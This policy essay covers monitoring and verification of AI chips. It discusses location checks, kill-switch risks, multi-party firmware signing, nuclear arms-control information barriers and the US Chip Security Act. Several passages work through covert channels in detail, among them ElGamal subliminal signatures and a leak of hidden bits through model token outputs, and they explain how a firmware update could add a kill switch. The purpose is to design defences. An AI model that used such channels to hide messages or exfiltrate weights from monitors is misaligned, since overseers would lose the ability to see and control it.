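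The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that because American hospitals and the military use the same chips as foreign buyers, a flaw in the location check could reveal where sensitive systems are or let attackers disable them. This assumes that outsiders can reach the check's code and that the code is closely connected to the rest of the chip, both of which depend on the design. The Center also notes that the Senate's version of the Chip Security Act would have officials study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips work, and concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. But the provision calls only for a study, so this conclusion depends on a prediction that the government would later require such modifications.

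The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a ping-based check could not read data, slow the chip down or turn it off. The check would use the same authenticated channels as attestation, and the owner would control the software. Unlike the Clipper chip, it would need no new hardware. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the check "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

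These replies depend on the firmware doing only what its supporters describe, even after every update. They also depend on the owner having real control, but an owner who would lose its supply of chips by refusing the check has hardly any. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that he did not think adding the check would be much work for NVIDIA. That would make a mandate easier to carry out, but it also means a later update could easily change what the chip does.

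Part of the dispute is about what "backdoor" means. The Action Fund defines it as "hidden, undocumented system access", which would exclude any check that a manufacturer announces. But it also calls Clipper a backdoor, which the government announced. It is more useful to ask who controls the mechanism. By that test, a function that only signs random numbers is not a backdoor, but a firmware channel that the owner cannot refuse or inspect could be one.

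Supporters of location checks also point out that Apple can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. NVIDIA answers that the user controls such features. This difference is real, because a phone's owner wants to lock out a thief, while a chip mandate could lock out the owner.

### How an update could add a kill switch

The seven-day rule from the Fleet Intelligence example could also be added to a location check. In the simplest check, the chip signs the challenge and receives no result, so the update would also have to make the chip store a signed "pass" from the landmark and count the hours it has run since then. This needs no new hardware if the firmware already manages the chip's speed and power. A careful owner might notice the new incoming message, but an attacker could avoid sending one by making the chip treat any challenge it receives as a pass. The attacker could then disable a fleet by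 stopping the challenges and waiting a week.

A crude limit would work against an honest owner who did not expect it, but smugglers would try to remove the limit, so a regulator would need a more secure design to stop them.

A landmark could also send a secret challenge that works as a shutdown command. The owner can prevent this by putting an ordinary server between the chip and the landmark. The server hashes the landmark's challenge together with a random number of its own and gives the result to the chip to sign. It then sends the signature and the random number to the landmark, which can repeat the calculation and confirm that the reply is new. The landmark can no longer choose what the chip receives, and the hash adds almost no delay.

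The same server can protect against an update that waits for challenges to stop by sending the chip its own challenges. This works only if the chip doesn't check who sent a challenge. An update that requires signed challenges or signed passes should therefore alarm the owner, even if the supplier calls it a security improvement.

### Separating monitoring from control

These precautions still rely too much on the owner's vigilance. Designers of new chips can put the signing function in a separate component with no electrical connection to the controls for speed, power or memory. An attacker who took over that component could forge replies but could not slow the chip down. Older GPUs that get the check through a software update cannot have this separation, so their owners would depend more on the rules for approving updates.

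The component should accept one type of fixed-length message and return a single signature. It needs no command for changing settings and no general remote connection. Reviewers can check it more thoroughly if it contains less code, although even short designs can contain mistakes that reviewers miss. Abelson and colleagues cite a 1978 security protocol in which a researcher found a flaw 17 years later.

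The owner's server should also start each exchange, so it can block all incoming connections. To keep the checks unpredictable, the regulator could publish a notice at a random time and give owners 24 hours to contact a landmark. The landmark would choose the challenge only when the owner's server made contact. If no report arrived, the regulator would ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector. People who can hear that explanation should decide whether to punish the owner, and no automatic signal should go back to the chip.

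Both the owner and the regulator need records of their communications. The Athens intruders could turn off the log inside the telephone exchange, so the owner should keep its log on a separate computer. Every month, the regulator could publish the number of challenges its landmarks had sent under each licence. The owner could compare that number with its own log, a kind of check that Vodafone could not make. If the log showed more challenges, someone else might be using the channel.

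### Three signatures out of five

Abelson and colleagues thought the police would need access too quickly for keys to be split among several holders. Most firmware updates can wait a few days, so splitting control is much more practical here. It also avoids relying on one company's signing key, a weakness that attackers have exploited. The Stuxnet and Duqu 2 malware, for example, relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies.

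Suppose the supplier, the regulator, the buyer and two independent bodies each have a signing key. The chip stores the five matching public keys and installs an update only if at least three of the five have signed a hash of that exact file. Ten groups of three can authorize an update.

| Who signs | Number of such groups | Who is outvoted | What they could do if they colluded |
|---|---|---|---|
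| Supplier, regulator, one independent body | 2 | Buyer, other independent body | Add a kill switch |
| Supplier, buyer, one independent body | 2 | Regulator, other independent body | Weaken the location check |
| Regulator, buyer, one independent body | 2 | Supplier, other independent body | Install firmware that the supplier thinks is unsafe |
| Supplier, regulator, buyer | 1 | Both independent bodies | Ignore the reviewers' objections |
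| Supplier, both independent bodies | 1 | Regulator, buyer | Change the check against both sides' wishes |
| Regulator, both independent bodies | 1 | Supplier, buyer | Add a kill switch |
| Buyer, both independent bodies | 1 | Supplier, regulator | Remove the location check |

Any three parties can also block an update by refusing to sign, because only two signers are left. Two parties can neither approve an update nor block one, so the supplier and the regulator cannot add a kill switch on their own, and the buyer and one ally cannot block an urgent repair. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the buyer. All four include at least one independent body, so the buyer's safety depends heavily on who those bodies are.

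If each party independently has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its key, the chance that at least three do is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent

Suppose three of five parties must sign, and each has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its key. With a single key, the chance of compromise would be 5 percent. But the parties may not be independent. If the US government could order both the supplier and the regulator to sign, it would need only one more signature. The chance that at least one of the other three parties had lost control of its key is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The independent bodies should therefore be in different countries, outside American jurisdiction. The parties should also avoid relying on the same signature algorithm, because someone who broke it could forge all five signatures.

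Three signatures seem enough for ordinary repairs, but the chip could require four for changes to the monitoring component or to the list of public keys. The supplier, the regulator and one independent body could then no longer make these changes without another signature, but any two parties could block a change. A buyer who still feared being outvoted could ask for unanimity on these changes, which would give the regulator a veto too. The chip can enforce the stricter rule if the monitoring component has its own firmware file.

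The buyer's key raises a practical problem because thousands of companies use the same firmware. An elected association of buyers or a group of buyer states could hold the key. Individual owners would have to trust that association, but a smuggler who joined it could not use the key alone.

The signatures are useful only if the signers examine what they approve. Juniper's official releases contained the intruders' code for three years, and an accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing that part of its random number generator never ran. Each independent body should rebuild the firmware from its source code and review every change, including changes to constants. Each update should then go into a public log, with its signers' names, before any chip installs it.

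### An end date

Abelson and colleagues ask what would end an access programme if it cost too much, achieved too little or led to abuse. The question matters for AI chips because older chips may stay in use after the export rules change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that these chips could keep old flaws that security teams would still have to manage.

A mandate could expire after five years unless legislators renew it. The landmarks would then stop sending challenges, the regulator would delete the records it no longer needs, and the five parties would sign a final update that removes the monitoring code. The parties should agree to this in advance but not sign the update early, because a smuggler who obtained a copy could install it immediately. The chip must keep working at full speed whether or not the owner installs the update, because requiring renewed authorisation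 to keep it running would make the end date a kill switch.

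## Building equipment that rival states can both trust

Splitting control of the firmware among five signers works only if everyone accepts some of them as neutral. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit certain uses of AI, each would inspect the other's hardware and host inspections of its own, and they might not agree on any neutral third party. The inspector would fear that the host had rigged the monitoring device to report a pass, while the host would fear that the device leaked secrets along with its agreed answer.

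Arms-control engineers have worked for decades on equipment that rival states can both trust. In slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron use "certification" for the host's concern about whether the device protects sensitive information, and "authentication" for the inspector's concern about whether the result is true. Certification is harder if the inspector builds the device, because the inspector could hide a transmitter in it. Authentication is harder if the host builds it, because a host who also controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light" (quoted in Princeton Engineering, 2019).

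### The missile count

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a field of 1,000 silos, only some of which would hold a missile. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying a dummy load, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit all 1,000. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, and a Soviet-built cryptographic module inside the unit would sign the result so that the Soviets could check that the Americans had not forged it.

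Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the signature could carry hidden information as well as the answer. Ten bits are enough to number 1,024 silos, so a module that hid ten bits in its signature could reveal which silo it was in, while the Americans who read the message saw only the word "missile".

The National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The government eventually dropped the plan because of its cost. Some details of the story are doubtful. One reader of ScienceBlogs thinks Simmons confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile, and the blog's author could not work out the original trick from Simmons's account. Simmons later published versions of the trick that anyone can check, so the principle is not in doubt.

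Simmons presented the general problem in 1983 and published it as *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). A warden, who corresponds to the host in a treaty, lets two prisoners exchange messages only if he can read them. The prisoners authenticate each message so that the warden cannot forge one, and they hide their escape plan in the authentication data.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the simplest case, in which two different encrypted texts decrypt to the same message. The sender uses one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. A host who decrypts either text finds the expected message and forwards the text, along with the hidden bit.

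### How a signature hides a message

A signature scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal has room for much more than one bit. Everyone knows a prime number p and a base g. The signer has a secret key u and signs a report m in three steps:

1. Pick a random number r that shares no factor with p − 1.
2. Calculate x = gʳ, modulo p.
3. Find the number y for which m = u × x + r × y, modulo p − 1.

The signature consists of x and y, and anyone can check it with the public key gᵘ. Since any suitable r gives a valid signature, a dishonest device can use a secret message as r. A recipient who knows u then rearranges the equation:

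r = (m − u × x) / y, modulo p − 1

For example, let p = 23, g = 5 and u = 7. The report is the number 10 and the hidden message is 9. The device calculates 5⁹, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 23, so x = 11. The matching y is 17. The recipient calculates 10 − 7 × 11 = −67, which is the same as 21 modulo 22, and then divides by 17. Dividing by 17 modulo 22 means multiplying by 13, because 17 × 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 22. This gives 21 × 13 = 273, which leaves a remainder of 9, the hidden message. A host who doesn't know u sees only a valid signature on the number 10.

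Many modern devices use a version of this scheme based on elliptic curves, which leaves the signer the same freedom. With the common 256-bit size, one signature a day can carry about 256 hidden bits. Over a year, that comes to

365 × 256 = 93,440 bits, or about 11,700 bytes

This is enough for 365 secret keys of 256 bits each. It is far too little to steal a large model, but if the host stores the model encrypted, a single signature could carry the decryption key.

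Only someone who knows the signing key, such as a chipmaker that kept a copy of each device key, can read the full 256 bits. Anyone else can still receive a few bits, because the device can try random numbers until the last bits of x match the message. Sending 10 bits takes about 1,000 attempts on average and 20 bits about a million, which is still quick for a modern chip.

The same equation also lets anyone who can predict the random number r solve for u and sign false reports in the device's name. Both sides therefore have a reason to care where r comes from.

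### Closing the channel

One remedy is a unique signature scheme, in which each message has exactly one valid signature for a given key. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) explains that a sabotaged signer using such a scheme has too little randomness to hide anything in, provided that every signature it produces must be valid. Some forms of RSA, an older and widely used method, produce unique signatures.

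Requiring the device to calculate r from the message, instead of picking it at random, does not achieve the same thing. The host cannot check that the device obeyed, because any other r would also give a valid signature. Unique signatures also conflict with the move to post-quantum cryptography. A large quantum computer would break RSA, and the post-quantum signature standards ML-DSA and SLH-DSA both allow many valid signatures for the same message.

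Another remedy is to let both sides contribute to the random number. *True2F* (2018) does this for the small security tokens that people use to log in. A second computer, the firewall, takes part in making each signature. In a monitoring system, the host's server could play that role. Applied to the scheme above, the exchange works like this:

1. The server picks a number b and sends the chip a hash of it, so that it cannot change b later.
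2. The chip picks a number a and sends gᵃ to the server.
3. The server reveals b. The chip checks it against the hash and signs with r = a + b.
4. The server confirms that the x in the signature equals gᵃ × gᵇ, and only then forwards the signature.

In the example, the chip might pick 3 and send 5³, which is 10 modulo 23. If the server's number is 6, it calculates 5⁶, which is 8. The product is 80, or 11 modulo 23, so the server expects x = 11. The chip could not aim for a particular r, because it had to commit to its own number before receiving the server's. The server never learns the chip's number, so it cannot work out the signing key. Elliptic-curve signatures also come in two equally valid forms, and the chip could leak one bit by choosing between them, so the firewall in *True2F* makes that choice at random.

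A rigged chip could still fake a crash to discard unwanted results. The host should therefore count failed attempts and replace a chip that fails too often. Every report should also be the same length, with zeros filling any unused space, and be sent at a fixed time.

Simmons's treaty designs let the host read each message before releasing it, but this was awkward with a single shared key. A host who had the key in advance could have forged messages, so the host received each key only after the message had gone, too late to stop a leak. With public-key cryptography, the host can check each message first without being able to forge one. Reading a message before release catches extra text but not a secret inside a valid signature, so the host also needs one of the other remedies.

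The inspector and the host each need protection from the other, because the host could forge readings and the inspector could invent a violation. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes chaining two or more authentication channels together. A monitoring device could contain a signing part from each side, and a report would count only if both parts had signed the same reading. Neither side could then forge a report alone, an arbitrator could check a disputed one, and each side would need to trust only the part it had supplied.

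### Thirty years of information barriers

Signatures protect a reading after someone has taken it. Checking a nuclear warhead is harder because the reading itself is secret. Radiation from a warhead reveals its materials and their arrangement. Arms-control researchers have therefore tried to build information barriers, equipment that measures something secret but releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

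*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews these efforts. Some devices check attributes, such as whether an object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Template comparison needs only simple detectors and takes a few minutes, while checking attributes takes several hours. However, someone has to store the template, which is itself secret.

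Most of the devices became complicated, and every extra component was another place where either side could have hidden something. One American system, built to support talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, measured six attributes with four computers and used a fifth to combine the results, and its successor ran Windows XP.

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to develop an information barrier together. Its first prototype detected cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute for the material in a weapon. A later one was designed to measure the ratio of two forms of plutonium. The partners published the circuit diagrams and software, which let anyone check the design. But the device used a modern commercial processor, and a user who distrusted that chip could not verify it by reading the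 plans.

Kütt and Glaser conclude that no device has ever met the host's and the inspector's requirements at once. The host must be willing to use the device on a secret object, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which may require taking the device apart afterwards. These requirements conflict because a device that has just measured a warhead may still contain the measurement.

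### One device to use, the others to dismantle

Random selection avoids part of this conflict. If the host builds ten identical detectors, the inspectors can draw lots to decide which one will measure the warhead, and take the other nine home. The host can allow this because those nine have never been exposed to secret information.

A host who rigged all ten detectors would escape notice only if the inspectors overlooked the change nine times. A host who rigged only one would have a one in ten chance that the inspectors picked it for the measurement. With n detectors, the chance is 1/n. When the inspector builds the equipment, the host can make the random selection instead and look for transmitters.

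The method fails if the sabotage is too subtle for anyone to recognise, however many devices the parties dismantle. It also protects the two sides unequally once a site needs more than one device. Suppose an inspector supplies 20 units for a data centre that needs ten, and the host picks ten to dismantle. If five are rigged, the chance that all five escape dismantling is only about 1.6 percent, but a single rigged unit escapes half the time. A cheating host might have to rig many units to hide a large training run, while a spying inspector might need only one to leak a key. The host should therefore also control what each unit can send out.

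### A check that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a different kind of warhead check in 2014, based on zero-knowledge proofs. It aims a beam of neutrons through the warhead at detectors behind it. The pattern of hits would normally reveal the design, so the host preloads the detectors with the opposite pattern.

Suppose a genuine warhead lets about 1,500 neutrons reach one of the detectors. The host secretly preloads that detector with 3,500 counts, so it shows about 5,000 after the measurement. The host preloads 1,000 counts on a detector that 4,000 neutrons will reach. Every detector ends up near 5,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the pattern of neutrons the warhead lets through. If a fake lets 1,900 neutrons reach the first detector, the total is 5,400, well outside the normal variation of about 70.

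The host could try to cheat by choosing preloads that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the suspect object and which behind a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A set made for the fake has an even chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, where it would give the wrong total. After ten rounds, the chance that the cheating remains undetected is less than one in 1,000.

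The advantage over an ordinary information barrier is that no computer holds the secret measurement. The detectors can be vials of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles, so they have no electronics to sabotage.

### A processor older than the treaty

*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) presents the zero-knowledge method and a second option, which is to keep the electronics but use very old ones. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

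Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a 1970s processor in a warhead detector. It is so small and slow that it has little room for a hidden function, and nobody in the 1970s could have sabotaged it to defeat a detector whose hardware and software did not yet exist.

The device sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with those of a template. If M is the measured count in a range and T is the template's count, it calculates

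χ² = sum of (M − T)² / T over the 12 ranges

A small total means a match. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make a false one. They measured each item 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. Each measurement would take two to three minutes at the radiation levels they expect in a real inspection. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

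This was a laboratory test without a warhead, and not every part was old or simple. The detector needed two new circuit cards, one with a commercial power module and the other with a commercial chip that converts voltages into numbers. The age argument also depends on the processor being old, but factories still make the 6502, so a state could produce a doctored copy today. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining each chip with X-rays or confirming its age. Glaser and colleagues propose punched cards for the secret template, with public masks that reveal only the features both sides have agreed to show.

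### What carries over to AI chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers five families of possible AI agreements. According to a summary from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, several of them resemble past agreements on sensitive information and dual-use resources, and are roughly as verifiable. That is only partly encouraging, since no information barrier device for warheads has been accepted in three decades.

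Each nuclear power built its own warheads, so the dispute in warhead inspections was over the detector. In AI inspections, a Chinese host would have to worry about the chips as well as the monitor, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. If China inspected an American data centre, it would have to suspect that both the owner and the chipmaker were helping to falsify the results. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips. A chip's attestation can therefore convince only a side that trusts the chip's maker.

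The vintage approach cannot solve this directly. NVIDIA's H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as the 6502, and no processor from the 1970s could train a model or keep up with a data centre's traffic. But a very simple processor could do the last step of a check. A 6502 could compare two 32-byte hashes and switch on a green or red light in less than a millisecond.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* divides the work in a similar way. Fast, complicated machines re-run the declared jobs, while small separate components do the hashing, compare the results and control what leaves the room. Each of those components has to satisfy only one side.

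Random selection carries over best to small monitoring parts, because the parties can accept destroying some of them. The neutron method has no direct equivalent, because a training run leaves no physical pattern that a preloaded detector could cancel. The most similar method is the zero-knowledge proof of computation, which is still too slow for large training runs. Designers can still apply the neutron method's main idea by keeping the secret out of the monitoring equipment wherever possible.

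### Sealing existing chips in an enclosure

The guarantee processor described earlier would sit with an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* presents this device as a substitute for a neutral inspector, on the grounds that rival powers would struggle to find an institution they all trusted.

The enclosure helps a host who distrusts the AI chip, because the guarantee processor could block messages that the host had not approved. It would not stop a hidden function from disabling the chip, however, and both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, the only component that can read everything.

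The enclosures are also not ready. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the approach as needing research and development. Baker and colleagues also list tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved engineering problem.

### A monitor at the edge of the data centre

The traffic monitor that Cankaya and colleagues propose needs no processor that both sides trust. It sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, and handles outgoing data in five steps:

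1. The two sides toss a coin electronically. Each commits to a string of random bits, and then both reveal them. The device combines the strings, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can control the result.
2. A component called the warden uses these bits to overwrite the parts of each data packet that a sender can normally choose freely, such as port numbers.
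3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information.
4. The inspector's processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes towards the inspector. On the way, a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, gives the host a copy to check.
5. The host's own component sends the hashes on at regular intervals, so that the inspector's processor cannot signal through their timing. Another splitter shows the inspector whether the host has changed them.

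So each side watches the other's electronics through a component with no software. Cankaya and colleagues suggest building the processors from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, which would make it hard for a saboteur at the factory to plan an attack on those circuits. The argument for the 6502 is similar, but FPGAs are fast enough for a data centre.

An inspector could still guess short messages and check each guess by comparing hashes. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, so if the rest of the packet is predictable, the inspector may have only about 200,000 possible tokens to try. Hashing 100 packets together would make such guessing impractical.

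A dishonest host also has some ways left to smuggle out the results of secret work. The largest is the wording of the model's answers. The small differences that an inspector has to tolerate in a re-run leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This worst case assumes that the host controls every answer and the data centre runs at full capacity. Cankaya and colleagues think that software which gives exactly the same answer every time could nearly eliminate this leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published components for such software. Other routes carry much less data. For example, a host who faked the timing of ordinary hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits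 a day.

The monitor does not restrict hidden messages in incoming traffic. A Chinese host with American chips would still have to worry that an ordinary-looking request could trigger a kill switch. The monitor also cannot detect a radio transmitter or signals sent through the power supply, so both sides would have to guard the building. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete design in hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

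### Making a security part together

Rivals could also agree on one small security chip, publish its design and jointly supervise its manufacture. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that few companies would have to be involved if the part belonged inside a leading AI chip, since TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the fast memory beside them. Inspectors would have few sites to cover, but the most important are in Taiwan, whose status China and the United States dispute.

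Supervision would not be conclusive either. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find that no single technique gives enough protection and recommend layering several. Cankaya and colleagues draw on that survey to explain why they avoid shared processors. An attacker could corrupt a part of the design bought from another company, alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, or swap the chip inside its package, and no software update could repair the damage.

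A separate security chip is easier to check, because it can use an older manufacturing process that makes imaging practical. American and Chinese factories can both produce such chips, so the two countries would not have to share a production line. Each could make its own version of the same public design, and the device could accept a result only if both versions agreed. This applies Simmons's chained signatures to the whole component. However, either side could halt the reports by letting its own part fail, so the agreement would need to specify a response, such as a joint inspection within a few days.

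The table compares the three approaches.

| Approach | What both sides must accept | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted enclosure | A processor that can read all of a chip's traffic | Can follow what each chip does | One hidden function could expose everything |
| Monitor at the data centre's edge | Optical splitters, a public design and a guarded building | Works with any make of chip | Cannot see work whose results stay inside |
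| Jointly made security part | A shared design and a supervised factory | Small enough to inspect closely | Some factory tampering may escape every test |

The monitor at the edge looks like the best one to build first because it requires the least trust between the two sides, and they can replace its parts without touching the AI chips. Catching work that never leaves the building would also require other checks, such as power sensors or a re-run of declared jobs. The enclosure could follow if a shared design survived several years of attempts to break it.

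If states reached an agreement before any of this equipment was ready, people would have to do more of the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would be intrusive, but both sides already know how to search visitors and guard doors.

Engineers can start work on this equipment before diplomats start negotiating. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support working demonstrations later. Cankaya and colleagues say that a useful trial needs only one server that runs a model, one monitor and one server that checks the results. Teams from both countries could then try to smuggle a made-up secret past each other's components without putting a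 real model at risk.

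## Writing the limits into law and contracts

A supplier can change its firmware, and a regulator can later ask for more data, unless a law or contract prevents it. The Chip Security Act, which would make monitoring a condition of exporting American AI chips, is the obvious example. Lawmakers have written several versions in 19 months, and small changes in wording affect what an owner would have to reveal.

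### Where the bill stands

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a House version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised House version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

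The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it includes the Chip Security Act. On 9 December, the House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it before the president could sign it. Techkoll adds that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

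Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defense bill would add requirements for businesses to track their chips. They also cite Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying it contains a softened version of another chip measure. Negotiators may have changed the Chip Security Act too, so anyone relying on the June wording should compare it with the law the president signs.

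### How the mandate changed

The table compares the three earlier versions. The March 2026 column draws on the provisions quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and on the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The June column follows the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
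|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips and computers in four export-control categories | Advanced AI chips | Similar categories, but only data-centre products; no ordinary processors or network switches |
| What the owner must show | Where the chip is | That nobody has diverted it to a "destination of concern" | The same |
| Permitted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | Audits, attestations, pings and others | The same, if Commerce accepts them |
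| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with draft rules after 270 days |
| Reports to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Any failure to rule out diversion; tampering | The same, but only if Commerce chooses to require it |
| Stronger controls | Study within one year; Commerce must then require whatever it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may then require more | The same |
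| Register of chips | Commerce may record each chip's location and user | The same, with unlicensed companies also obliged to supply information | The same |

The owner now has to show only that the chips are not in a destination of concern, which the June text defines as a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. An owner in Johor could do this with a reply fast enough to rule out China, and would not have to show which side of the Singapore border the chips are on.

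The register undoes part of this improvement. The 2025 bill let Commerce demand information for it only from people with an export licence or other authorisation. The March version extended the duty to provide information to unlicensed companies involved in producing, selling or transferring the chips, according to CBO. The June text covers anyone involved in activities such as a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. A company that guards a data centre in Johor might have to tell Commerce who uses the machines. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. However, neither the 2025 bill nor the June text limits how long Commerce may keep the register.

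The change in reporting matters because it would cover ordinary faults. In 2025 a licence holder had to report credible information that something was wrong. Under the March version it would have to report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that all was well, even if the cause was a broken chip or a slow connection. If 0.45 percent of GPUs need replacing each year, a fleet of 10,000 will lose 45 a year to such faults. The March and June texts both allow "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due. Commerce would have to decide how long that is, and owners should want it to set a specific number of days.

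Commerce also chooses the mechanism, and under the June text it can set different requirements for different regions and companies. One option is a periodic attestation, in which a company states that all the chips are accounted for. Engineers use the same word for a signed message from a chip. An American cloud company or its subsidiary can use this option if it controls the chips throughout their life, but a Malaysian operator can use it only if Commerce decides that the operator is reliable. The least intrusive option is therefore easier for American companies to use than for foreign competitors running the same chips in the same town.

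Rehman objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for, rather than random ones. Rehman also assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which may be true, but the change came early. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives already listed audits and company certifications, and an August draft had the one-year deadline (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Stronger controls could now take about four years to arrive, two for the study and two for the new requirements.

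The instructions for that study have also changed. Cotton's bill required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods" and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. It also allowed Commerce to consider extra mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective it thought appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the study could lead to workload checks and kill switches.

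The June text mentions neither, which weakens that warning. But Commerce would still examine any method it thought appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", and its initial assessment would cover ways to detect whether someone had illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip. Access can include remote use, so an official could cite the June text as a basis for studying workload checks.

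### Reading the kill-switch clause

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but Cotton's 2025 bill does not mention them. The words the Action Fund quotes match a clause under the heading "Rules of construction" in the June 2026 text. Under that clause, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

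A rule of construction guides courts and officials in reading a law. Three simple sentences show how far this one goes:

- Commerce must require a kill switch.
- Nothing here directs Commerce to require a kill switch.
- Commerce may not require a kill switch.

Only the last is a ban, and the June text uses the second. The difference matters because, under another provision, Commerce "may" require enhanced mechanisms after its study, which is permission rather than a direction. The rules of construction also leave Commerce's other export-control powers intact, so officials could try to make geofencing a condition of a licence without relying on the Act.

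The clause would still help a chipmaker challenge a kill-switch rule, because it is evidence of what Congress wanted. But it concerns only what the Act directs Commerce to do, so it would not help an owner whose supplier added a kill switch voluntarily. Two neighbouring protections are limited in the same way. One covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and the other covers mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, though the text does not define "meaningfully".

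A real ban could read: "No official may require, and no supplier may install, a function that lets anyone except the owner disable, slow or restrict a covered product." It should also state that it overrides Commerce's other export-control powers. The supporters' description will be correct if the final law replaces the verb "direct" with a plain prohibition.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The article summarises an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".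 The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the reporters asked it to confirm his account.

A politician's memory of private talks is weak evidence, especially when the politician wants the bill to pass. NVIDIA's conduct is more persuasive. It decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which suggests that it believes it can monitor their chips at scale. *A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025) also describes a working ping check for the H100, which a small team of generalist software engineers built in a few weeks. Neither example shows that a check would defeat a determined smuggler, and building one that does is harder than building one that works for honest owners.

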